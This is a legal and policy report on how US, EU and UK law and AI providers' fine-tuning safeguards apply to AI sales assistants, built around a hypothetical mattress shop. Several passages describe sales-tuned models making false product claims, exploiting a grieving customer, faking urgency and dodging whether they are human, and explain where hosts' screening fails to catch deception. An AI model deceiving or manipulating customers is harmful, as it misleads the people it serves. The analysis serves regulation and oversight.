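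Ferguson's September remarks are compatible with the Rytr dissent, although Zweifel-Keegan presents them as part of a shift since then. In Rytr's case, the FTC wanted to hold a toolmaker liable for what its customers might do, whereas Ferguson was talking about companies that use agents themselves. For a sales assistant, the same reasoning puts responsibility mainly on the deployer.

Nobody told Larkfield's assistant to give false information about latex, so the example of a tool that follows an order doesn't quite fit. This doesn't matter for a deception charge, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone gave such an order or intended to deceive.

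Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story." Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need secure records of who authorised a task, what the agent was allowed to do and which limits were enforced. Larkfield should probably also keep the training data and the reward formula, since the model could have learned to pressure customers in training, and its prompt wouldn't show that. The speech doesn't create a legal duty to keep any of this, but it does suggest what the FTC would ask for.

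### Undisclosed steering

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that could affect sponsored recommendations. The FTC argues that users reasonably expect AI systems to try to give the best answer they can, because companies advertise them that way. A company that secretly trains its system to pursue a different objective is therefore likely to be deceiving users. It can avoid this by disclosing the objective clearly, prominently and persistently; a sentence in the terms of service is not enough.

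The proposal came out of a political dispute over AI outputs. President Trump had ordered the FTC to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs of AI models," and the FTC (2026) presented the proposal as a response to companies that distort outputs for ideological reasons. The agency argues that a Colorado law against discrimination by AI could force companies to distort outputs in this way, and that federal law overrides the state law where the two conflict.

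The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) doesn't seem to have been finalised, as the official record still listed it as proposed at the end of August. Even a final version would not be binding. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) calls a policy statement the least binding tool the agency has, and notes that almost all the examples in this one are hypothetical.

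The proposal's reasoning would still cover some commercial steering. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes it as covering "ideological or other objectives." Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the test is whether a company steers answers away from what users asked for or reasonably expect, whatever its motive. A company would fit that description well if it promised impartial advice from a general chatbot but secretly made the chatbot favour sponsors' products.

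Larkfield's assistant is a harder case, because shoppers know that a mattress shop wants to sell mattresses and probably don't expect it to mention a better one at another shop. But if Larkfield advertises the assistant as a way to "find the right mattress for you" and trains it to favour whichever mattress earns the most, it has created an expectation that the training undermines. It doesn't matter much that Larkfield never asked for selective caveats, because it chose profit as the training objective.

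The FTC could probably bring such a case without the proposal, since an undisclosed objective can be a material omission under the ordinary test. In the book experiment, unlabelled persuasion greatly increased the share of people choosing a sponsored book, which would help the FTC show that steering can change purchases. But adding a warning and labels made no statistically significant difference, which a company could cite to argue that the missing disclosure wasn't material. The same result suggests that companies could meet the FTC's disclosure standard and still steer most customers to the sponsored product.

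The proposal excludes ordinary hallucinations, meaning errors that come from a model's technical limits. This exclusion doesn't excuse the latex claim, because it applies to a theory about what AI companies imply when they describe their systems, and Larkfield made an explicit false claim about a mattress.

### Criticism of the proposal

Sayyed supports parts of the proposal but argues that it assumes what the FTC would have to prove. Sayyed considers much of the advertising it relies on, such as "Like an expert in your pocket," to be puffery, and points out that different companies have promised different things. For implied claims that aren't clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC's 1983 policy calls for evidence of how consumers understand them, such as surveys. The proposal cites a figure that users accept over 90% of AI answers without checking. Sayyed argues that this may show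 that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how companies trained the model.

This is a strong objection, and it applies to shops too. If a survey found that Larkfield's customers assume the assistant favours profitable mattresses, the FTC would struggle to show that the lack of disclosure misled them.

Sayyed also objects that the proposal treats undisclosed efforts to promote equity as suspect but exempts undisclosed safety refusals. Either kind can frustrate what a user wants, so Sayyed would apply the same test to every undisclosed objective, asking whether it departs from what consumers expect and whether the difference matters to them. That test would cover hidden sponsorship more clearly than the FTC's own examples do.

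Others reject the idea altogether. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects, and that the proposal doesn't identify a single deceived consumer. In their joint comments, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that nobody can build a model without making choices about values. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* urges the FTC to abandon the proposal, which it says treats efforts to remove bias as a loss of accuracy.

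The free-speech objection is weaker for sales because a court can check whether a company paid for a recommendation, whereas it would have trouble deciding which answer about a historical injustice is most accurate. Sayyed suggests limiting the theory to facts a court can check, such as whether the system followed a stated rule or consulted the sources it named.

### Telling customers that they are talking to AI

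Section 5 has no specific rule on whether a sales agent must identify itself as AI. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law, comes closer by restricting calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A business generally needs a person's consent before making such a call, and the FCC's rules require written consent for sales calls. After a 2025 Supreme Court decision, trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law.

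People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, so a thousand calls could cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million. But someone who has consented to automated calls may still not be told during the call that the voice belongs to a machine. A company with valid consent could be tempted to leave this out, since Luo and colleagues found in 2019 that chatbots sold far more when they didn't say what they were.

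Several states regulate disclosure directly:

- California has banned the use of online bots to sell things by deceiving people since 2019, but only where the user intends to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. A clear disclosure avoids liability.
- Maine passed a law in 2025 that requires businesses to tell consumers about a chatbot if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human.
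- Utah requires businesses to admit that they are using generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. Its law also prevents them from defending a consumer-protection violation by arguing that the AI made the statement.

Suppose a model trained on sales learns to dodge the question "are you a real person?" because customers who get a straight answer buy less. Its deployer could argue that there was no intent to mislead anyone. That might be a defence under California's bot law, but it would be much less useful in Maine, where the test is what a reasonable customer would believe. Javo's greeting, which introduces it as an AI shopping assistant, would probably satisfy all three laws, as long as Javo also gives a straight answer when a customer asks whether it is a person.

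From 1 January 2027, a California law known as AB 1609 will give businesses 15 minutes to transfer a customer from an automated system to a person or book a call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in revenue, and fines can reach $5,000 per violation. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, has stopped charging for AI conversations that a human finishes. A small retailer like Larkfield would be exempt, so its customers would still depend on whether the assistant had learned to transfer them to a person when they asked.

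## European rules on manipulative AI and on modified models

If Larkfield sold to customers in the European Union, its assistant would come under the AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. It also bans manipulative AI, but only where the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Most dishonest selling therefore falls under older consumer law, which has no such condition. A company that fine-tunes a model also takes on duties under the Act, though fewer than one might expect.

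### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act applies to companies that supply an AI system and to companies that use one. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises the ban, which has four elements:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Distorting people's behaviour is either the objective or the effect.
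3. The distortion is material, meaning that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. Significant harm results, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained these elements in guidelines in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but they are the best available indication of how regulators will interpret the ban.

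Larkfield's assistant urges the widow to order tonight while it keeps returning to her husband's death. Playing on someone's grief in this way is better described as manipulative than subliminal. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, subliminal techniques may use sounds, images or touch too brief or subtle for a person to notice, so they will rarely come up in a text chat.

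The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that, despite the word "purposefully", the Commission's guidelines require only that the system use the technique, not that any human intend to deceive. The second element can also be met by the effect alone, without the objective. So the ban could cover a model that had learned from sales records that grieving customers buy when reminded of their loss, even if nobody at Larkfield knew.

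For the third element, the guidelines borrow from EU consumer law, which defines a material distortion in almost the same words. An experiment can supply part of the proof, as in the book study by Salvi and colleagues, where the assistant's persuasion led many people to a sponsored book they would not have chosen otherwise. A regulator would still have to show that the assistant impaired their ability to make an informed decision, since good arguments also change what people choose.

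The case probably fails on the fourth element, significant harm, because the widow has paid €600 for a mattress she can return within 100 nights. Under the guidelines, systems that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm are in principle outside the ban. The Commission weighs how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm can be undone. An assistant that used the same technique to sell her an unsuitable investment for her life savings would be much more likely to break the law.

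Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. In the sales experiments, OpenAI's models promoted payday loans to simulated customers in financial distress. This is closer to what the Act prohibits than anything else in those experiments, because real borrowers could lose far more than someone buying a mattress.

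### Lawful persuasion

The guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion." DLA Piper describes lawful persuasion as presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions while explaining the system's objectives and how it works. An appeal to emotion therefore does not by itself make a sales pitch manipulative. The law firm Wiggin lists several factors that help distinguish the two: how transparent the system is, whether its design undermines people's autonomy, whether it complies with other laws, and whether the user has consented.

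Larkfield's assistant is safe when it tells a customer worried about firmness that she can return the mattress, and fairly safe when it openly recommends the shop's own products. Personalised advertising, such as ByteDance's ad titles for office workers, is "not inherently manipulative" in the Commission's view. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds the condition that the ads must not use techniques that subvert people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities.

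The book assistants that hid their sponsorship would do badly on transparency, but the ban would not cover them, because choosing one ebook over another causes no one significant harm. The harm requirement often decides a sales case without anyone having to answer the harder question of where persuasion becomes manipulation.

Telling customers that they are talking to an AI is not a complete defence. This duty applies in addition to the ban on manipulative AI, so an assistant could disclose that it is an AI and still manipulate a customer illegally. The Commission recognises dark patterns, interface designs that trick or pressure people, as an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

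### The law that covers the latex claim

Larkfield's false latex claim is deceptive and changes what customers buy. If hundreds of customers overpaid, a regulator could argue that their combined loss was significant harm to a group, but that would stretch a ban meant for serious cases. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is much easier to apply.

The Commission calls the directive a "general safety net" in the explanatory text of its proposal to replace it, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The directive covers misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling before, during and after a purchase. It applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, including traders based elsewhere. Each member state puts the directive into effect through its own law.

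Under Article 6 of the directive, a false statement about what a product is made of is misleading if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, but still can't check what is inside a mattress. The latex claim therefore breaks the rule, and nobody has to measure the harm. Authorities can also require Larkfield to produce evidence for its factual claims and may treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate.

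In a 2015 case about the Hungarian cable company UPC, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving wrong information to a single customer could be a misleading practice, regardless of the company's intention. Even at the low rate found in Javo's audit, Larkfield's assistant would make a few unsupported claims every week. Any of these that was false and likely to affect a purchase could break the law, although no authority is likely to pursue every one.

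Under the directive, a seller can also mislead customers by presenting correct statements in a deceptive way or by leaving out information they need. An assistant that attaches true caveats only to the less profitable mattress may therefore break the law. Some practices are illegal in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer will end soon, so a regulator would have a strong case against Larkfield's midnight sale.

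The widow's case is harder. Authorities deciding whether selling is aggressive consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. They must also find harassment, coercion or undue influence, and undue influence requires a position of power over the customer, which a mattress shop may not have. It is also unclear whether Larkfield knew of her loss if she told only the chatbot and no employee read the conversation.

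Unlike Section 5 in the United States, the directive requires that customers harmed by unfair practices have access to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or ending the contract. It also defines a trader to include anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf, so a company that runs a sales agent for a shop might share the liability.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act regulates models separately from the systems built on them. Qwen3-32B is a model, while Javo, with its chat window, catalogue search and filter, is a system. The company legally classed as the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some duties are lighter for open-weights models. AISO Boost would have these duties if fine-tuning Qwen made it the provider of a new general-purpose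 model.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this threshold is only a guide. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm.

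The European Commission (2025) set out two ways to estimate training compute in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. One starts from the hardware. Javo's training took 2,240 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training never reaches that speed, so the calculation assumes 40% of it:

$$C_{\text{Javo}} \approx 2{,}240 \times 3{,}600 \times 9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 3.2\times10^{21}$$

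The other starts from the model's architecture. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, or fragment of text. Qwen3-32B has about 32.8 billion weights, and its developers reported training on about 36 trillion tokens:

$$C_{\text{Qwen}} \approx 6 \times 32.8\times10^{9} \times 36\times10^{12} \approx 7.1\times10^{24}$$

Javo's fine-tuning therefore used about 0.05% of the original compute. The threshold is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 740 times what AISO Boost used. The company would have needed nearly six years of training on its 32 chips to reach it. The 40% figure is an assumption, but even at the chips' full speed the share would be 0.11%.

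A company that can't find or estimate the original compute uses a fixed figure instead. Freshfields, another law firm, gives this as a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Javo's training would be about a tenth of the lower limit, so AISO Boost would be below the threshold either way. Using an adapter would make little difference to the calculation, because the limit is based on operations rather than changed weights, and each training step still runs through the frozen part of the model.

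Compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. A small adapter made Chang and colleagues' model far more likely to argue for conspiracy theories, and preference training seems to have made the version of Javo without limits worse at following a store's rules. Both runs used very little compute compared with the original training. The underlying test might not cover such changes either, because a habit of arguing or over-promising is not obviously a new capability or a systemic risk.

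However, lowering the threshold would do little to protect customers. The duties of a model's provider mostly concern documentation and copyright, so a company could fulfil all of them and still deceive customers, for example by selling polyurethane as latex.

### Duties that remain after fine-tuning

The European Commission applies no compute threshold to systems. Under its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that modifies an existing generative system with new training data and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. The original provider remains responsible for the original system. The company can therefore be the legal provider of a sales assistant but not of the model inside it.

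| Company | Role under the AI Act | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Provider of the model | Meet the duties for general-purpose models |
| AISO Boost | Provider of the system | Design Javo to identify itself, mark generated content where required, and supply no system covered by the ban |
| A shop that uses Javo under that name | Deployer | Avoid banned uses, and obey consumer law as a trader |
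| Larkfield, if it trains and runs its own assistant | Provider and deployer of the system | All the duties in the two rows above |

Under the EU AI Act, a provider includes a company that has an AI system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name. If AISO Boost built an assistant that Larkfield launched as its own, Larkfield might be the provider even if it had never trained a model. Their contract could divide the work and the costs, but it couldn't remove Larkfield's duties under the Act.

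The Commission doesn't treat a company that only commissions advertising as a deployer if the company lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. Consumer law still applies to the claims in the finished ad.

### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. This rules out the delayed disclosure that Luo and colleagues described in 2019.

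Disclosure is unnecessary if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, in the circumstances, that they are dealing with an AI. The final guidelines also call for special consideration of children and other vulnerable people, according to TrustArc, a privacy company. A chat window labelled "Emma from Larkfield" would probably need a disclosure. Javo's greeting should satisfy the rule as long as people see it.

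Other parts of Article 50 affect marketing:

- Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. There is an exception for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter what the user supplied. A tool like Meta's might qualify when it fixes an advertiser's grammar, but probably not when it writes a new selling point.
- A deployer must label a deepfake, such as an AI-generated celebrity in an advertisement.
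- A deployer must tell people if a system infers their emotions from biometric data. This could apply to a telephone agent that detects frustration in a customer's voice.

Only the marking duty has a later start for existing systems. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives systems on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply. The delay came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that chatbot disclosure got no such extension. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, a category that doesn't normally include shopping assistants.

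The fine for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. If Larkfield had a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine would be €600,000. The limits for breaking the ban on manipulation are €35 million and 7%, so Larkfield's maximum fine would be €1.4 million.

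The ban has applied since February 2025, but enforcement has barely started. According to the Commission, its enforcement powers and those of national market surveillance authorities date from August 2026. No authority appears to have published a decision applying Article 5(1)(a) to a sales assistant, so the Commission's guidelines remain untested in such cases.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

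On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The existing rules on misleading and aggressive selling would carry over, so the latex claim would still be illegal. The new provisions are more relevant to manipulation without false claims.

Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it would not require significant harm. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but only for online platforms. The new rule could therefore cover an ordinary shop like Larkfield. It is less clear whether the rule would cover the sentences a chatbot writes or only the buttons and menus around them.

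The proposal might also make the widow's case easier, because its test for a vulnerable consumer would include a person whose judgement is impaired by a specific misfortune or circumstance. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this recognition that vulnerability can come from someone's situation as well as from age or disability. They also think AI agents need further study before anyone can tell whether the proposal protects consumers well.

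A longer list of practices would be illegal in all circumstances. It has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns, according to Dolejš's Czech trade press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. One is creating an impression of scarcity, which the auditors in the Javo trial also looked for.

Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. It would not cover Larkfield's assistant while the assistant only answered questions, but it could once the assistant placed orders itself. On first use, the customer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases or none. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, considers the rule on conflicts of interest the sharpest part. If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant,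 the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the customer has chosen to confirm no purchases.

This rule would clearly affect an agent that earns commissions from several shops. It applies less clearly to a retailer's own assistant, since everyone knows that Larkfield profits from its own sales. It is harder to say whether Larkfield would have to disclose that it trained the assistant to favour mattresses with higher margins. Judging by the labels in the book experiment, disclosure might not change much, but asking for confirmation at least gives the customer another chance to refuse.

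The Commission's proposal leaves out a general ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, although the preferred option in its impact assessment included one. That ban would have applied more directly to persuasive advertising. The proposed text bans ads based on profiling only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data such as health information.

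The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain cross-border infringements. None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after that text enters into force.

### The United Kingdom

Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Fairness Act is part of UK law. The main British statute here is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Its consumer rules were coming into force in April 2025, when Lewis Silkin's *The consumer law revolution continues in the EU* (2025) described the EU's plans. The British rules replaced regulations based on the EU directive and kept much of its structure, including the bans on misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling. The latex claim would be illegal in Britain for much the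 same reasons as in the EU.

The larger change is in enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Previously it had to go to court. In November 2025 it opened its first cases under these powers. One concerned whether the furniture retailer Wayfair's time-limited sales ended when the company said they would. Larkfield's midnight sale raises the same question.

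The CMA has also told businesses, in published guidance, that they are responsible for what their AI agents tell customers just as they are for what their staff tell them, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A British shop that used Javo could not defend a false claim by pointing out that AISO Boost had trained the model.

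## OpenAI's fine-tuning service: a refused election job and an accepted sales job

Consumer law mostly applies after a seller has misled someone. A company that hosts fine-tuning can step in before any customer talks to the model, because it receives the training data and holds the finished weights. El and Zou tried to repeat their Stanford simulation with GPT-4o mini, whose weights OpenAI keeps on its own servers. OpenAI's service flagged the election job as unsafe and declined it, but trained the model on the sales and social media data.

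After the sales training, GPT-4o mini won between 54.9% and 58.1% of simulated purchases when competing against its untuned version, 4.9 to 8.1 percentage points above an even split. The gain probably didn't come from matching the shoppers' writing style, because GPT-4o mini also played the shoppers and the untuned seller already wrote like them. El and Zou don't report a misrepresentation rate for this model, so it is unclear whether the training made it less honest.

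### The same method with a different subject

The two jobs had almost the same design, except that the sales pitches were for electronics and the election pitches were for real congressional candidates.

The refusal is consistent with OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines banned campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate or party. A file with hundreds of speeches for real candidates appears to fit that definition, even if every speech is accurate.

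This kind of filter sorts jobs by what the text is about. The risk El and Zou were studying came from the training objective, which was to keep whatever the audience liked, whether the text was an election speech or a smartwatch pitch. That objective is also hard to detect in the data, because rejection fine-tuning discards the losing pitch and OpenAI cannot tell from the file that a vote chose the winner.

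The host can learn more from a file for preference optimisation, because it includes both the preferred and the rejected replies. Suppose Larkfield uploads 2,000 pairs, and a checker finds unsupported claims in 90 of the preferred replies and 50 of the rejected ones. The host would then know, before spending anything on training, that training on Larkfield's data would reward unsupported claims.

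El and Zou conclude that OpenAI has strict safeguards for elections and no comparable constraints on sales. Their own jobs fit that conclusion, but they describe only one refusal, and OpenAI's checks have been erratic. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a dataset had passed the safety tests and later failed them with the same settings. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another customer found that OpenAI's public moderation tool approved almost all of the examples in a file that the fine-tuning service then refused. These are complaints from individual developers, but they are a reason not to infer a fixed rule from one rejected job.

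### What the usage policies forbid

A host can first act through its contract, since customers agree to a usage policy before they upload anything. The table compares three current policies: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Subject | OpenAI, effective 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, effective 12 November 2026 | Google, last modified 17 December 2024 |
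|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Bans use "to manipulate or deceive people" | Bans deceptive products, fake reviews and misleading information about a person or company | Bans "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" |
| Manipulation | Same clause, plus a ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Bans manipulative techniques that "distort behavior by impairing decision-making" | No clause on manipulating people |
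| Bots that pose as people | Bans impersonation, with no specific rule on chatbots | Bans bots that claim to be human, and requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI | Bans claiming that a human alone created the content, in order to deceive |
| Political persuasion | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans misleading political information and fabricated endorsements | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes, in order to deceive |

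None of the three has a clause on fine-tuned models. This matters little while the model stays on the company's servers, because using it there still counts as using the service. A shop whose sales assistant is hosted by OpenAI has to follow OpenAI's policy, however it trained the assistant.

Anthropic's clause on manipulation uses much of the EU AI Act's wording but leaves out its requirement of significant harm. An assistant that keeps reminding a widow of her husband's death to sell her a €600 mattress could therefore break Anthropic's policy, even though the EU ban would probably not cover it.

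The policies are less clear about false claims that nobody intended. Several of Google's clauses apply only when someone acts "in order to deceive." OpenAI bans using its services to deceive people, but a shop whose model learned to say "natural latex" could argue that it had used the service to sell mattresses. American deception law covers such claims because it does not require intent. Each company decides how to apply its own policy and can suspend a customer without proving intent to a court.

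Providers' rules could also fail to cover selective caveats. Anthropic bans hiding who sponsors a message only when the message is meant to influence public opinion, officials or "other decision-makers." That wording seems aimed at lobbying, and only a generous reading would extend it to a shopper choosing between two mattresses. OpenAI's general ban on manipulation fits better, if OpenAI chose to apply it.

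OpenAI bans political campaigning, whether or not it is honest. Anthropic also had a broad restriction, but in 2025 it narrowed the rule to deceptive or disruptive uses and to the targeting of voters. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the November 2026 version also dropped the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. Anthropic now seems to allow honest campaign speeches.

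The same revision put Anthropic's rules on fake accounts, fake outlets and similar schemes into one section. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the section covers commercial as well as political deception, after the company caught commercial firms, among others, using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. If someone checks that they are followed, rules about how a message misleads people would suit sales better than a list of forbidden subjects.

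Since 20 November, OpenAI has barred customers from using its models to write, select or score training material for models meant to replace its own, unless their agreement allows it. Anthropic bans training any AI model on Claude's output without permission. El and Zou used GPT-4o mini's votes to pick the training examples for Llama and Qwen. A retailer that copied their method today to replace an assistant running on an OpenAI model could break OpenAI's policy, even if every sales pitch were true.

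### Screening the training data

Microsoft's hosted service scans the uploaded examples before training. In a March 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft says that a job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity, and its sample error message lists hate, self-harm and violence. Larkfield's chat transcripts contain none of these, though they include a salesperson's polite promise of next-day delivery to every village.

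Even for the harms it covers, screening can be evaded, as Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, warned in 2024.

Checking sales data for false claims requires facts about the product. El and Zou's examples happened to include them, because each prompt contained the listing that the pitch was supposed to follow. A host could have automatically compared the two and removed pitches that mentioned unlisted materials. Old chat transcripts usually lack product facts. If a salesperson wrote "this one is latex" in 2023, the host can't tell whether that was true without Larkfield's catalogue from that year. Larkfield can check, so a host could reasonably ask customers with sales data to attach product sheets or certify that they have checked the data themselves.

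### Testing the tuned model

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it from use if too many answers in any category fail. Six of the categories concern hate, harassment, violence or self-harm, and two concern sexual content. The others are illicit acts, propaganda, two grades of sensitive data, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. None of the 13 covers deception or false claims about products, so a model that describes polyurethane as latex in every conversation could pass them all.

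OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations. But it plans to shut down its evaluation dashboard and the interface behind it on 30 November 2026, and now refers customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

A useful test for a sales model would give it product sheets with gaps, such as a watch case with no stated material, and count how often it invented the missing details. The host would compare the results with the base model's on the same sheets. Small effects would be hard to detect. The untuned Llama in the Stanford simulation misrepresented about 2.3% of products. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a host would need about 1,000 pitches from each model, which takes little compute. To detect the rise to 2.6% in El and Zou's headline result, it would need about 36,000 from each. A routine test could therefore catch a model that had learned to misrepresent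 products often, but it would miss a change as small as the one El and Zou reported.

Results also vary from run to run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models, from two base models and two datasets. Changing only the random seed used in training, or the temperature, which sets how random the answers are, altered the safety scores, often substantially. A model near the pass mark could therefore fail a test and pass when retested, which might also explain some of the complaints on OpenAI's forum.

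OpenAI has a separate framework for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons. When the company revised it in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune (2025). The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI assesses before a release, leaving it to usage policies and monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, confirms that the company still runs some safety checks on all fine-tuned models. The revision made little difference for sales models, since the framework was never meant to catch false statements about things like delivery dates.

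### Monitoring and suspension

Once the model is in use, a host can read what customers ask and what the model answers. According to OpenAI's guide, software sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. It can also block a single end user.

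This would do little to stop a dishonest sales assistant. The guide describes the process for GPT-5 and later models, but OpenAI lists only versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning. The only enforcement the guide describes in any detail concerns suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. The process also classifies requests, and in a sales chat the request is a customer's harmless question about whether the mattress is latex, while the false claim comes in the reply. If OpenAI blocked the end user, it would block the customer the assistant had misled.

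Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes both automated systems and human review. Anthropic says its Safeguards Team monitors use and may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a customer. Suspension is a powerful sanction against a shop that uses a hosted model. Larkfield, for example, has no copy of the weights, so its assistant would stop working the same day.

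Monitoring would also give a host its best information about false claims. Larkfield's software pastes the relevant product sheet into each request, so the host has both the sheet that lists polyurethane foam and the reply that calls it latex. A program could compare the two and count how often the same error recurred across hundreds of chats. A host could do this for every shop on its service without any knowledge of the products. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe such a check. Running one would cost money, and some businesses would object to a supplier auditing their sales conversations, although the supplier already handles them.

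The comparison would still miss true but one-sided statements, such as caveats attached only to the less profitable mattress.

### Which services are left

OpenAI's checks will soon matter less because the company is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. Since 2 July 2026, it has refused new jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. GPT-4o mini shuts down on 14 January 2027, along with any tuned versions, such as El and Zou's sales models. Tessl, a software company, suggests that stronger general models have reduced the need for tuning. If so, companies will rely more on prompts to make models sell, and a host can read a prompt more easily than it can interpret a model's weights.

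A shop that still wants to train a model can use another provider, such as Microsoft or Together AI. Microsoft keeps the tuned model on its own cloud, so it can apply every check described above. Together AI trains open-weights models, including with adapters, and lets customers download the result. It could refuse a job or test the finished model, but after the download it can't monitor the assistant or switch it off. The shop may then not find out what the model says about latex until it talks to a customer.

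### Advertising platforms as a second checkpoint

Sellers who train their models privately still have to follow the rules of the platforms where they advertise. Meta's advertising standards ban deceptive and misleading practices, and Google's policy on misrepresentation also covers ads that leave out relevant information about a product. Both apply to the finished ad, regardless of who trained the model or what it was rewarded for, so they avoid the weakness of a subject filter. But a reviewer sees only the ad and the page it links to, not the mattress, so the ad looks accurate if Larkfield's product page repeats the latex claim.

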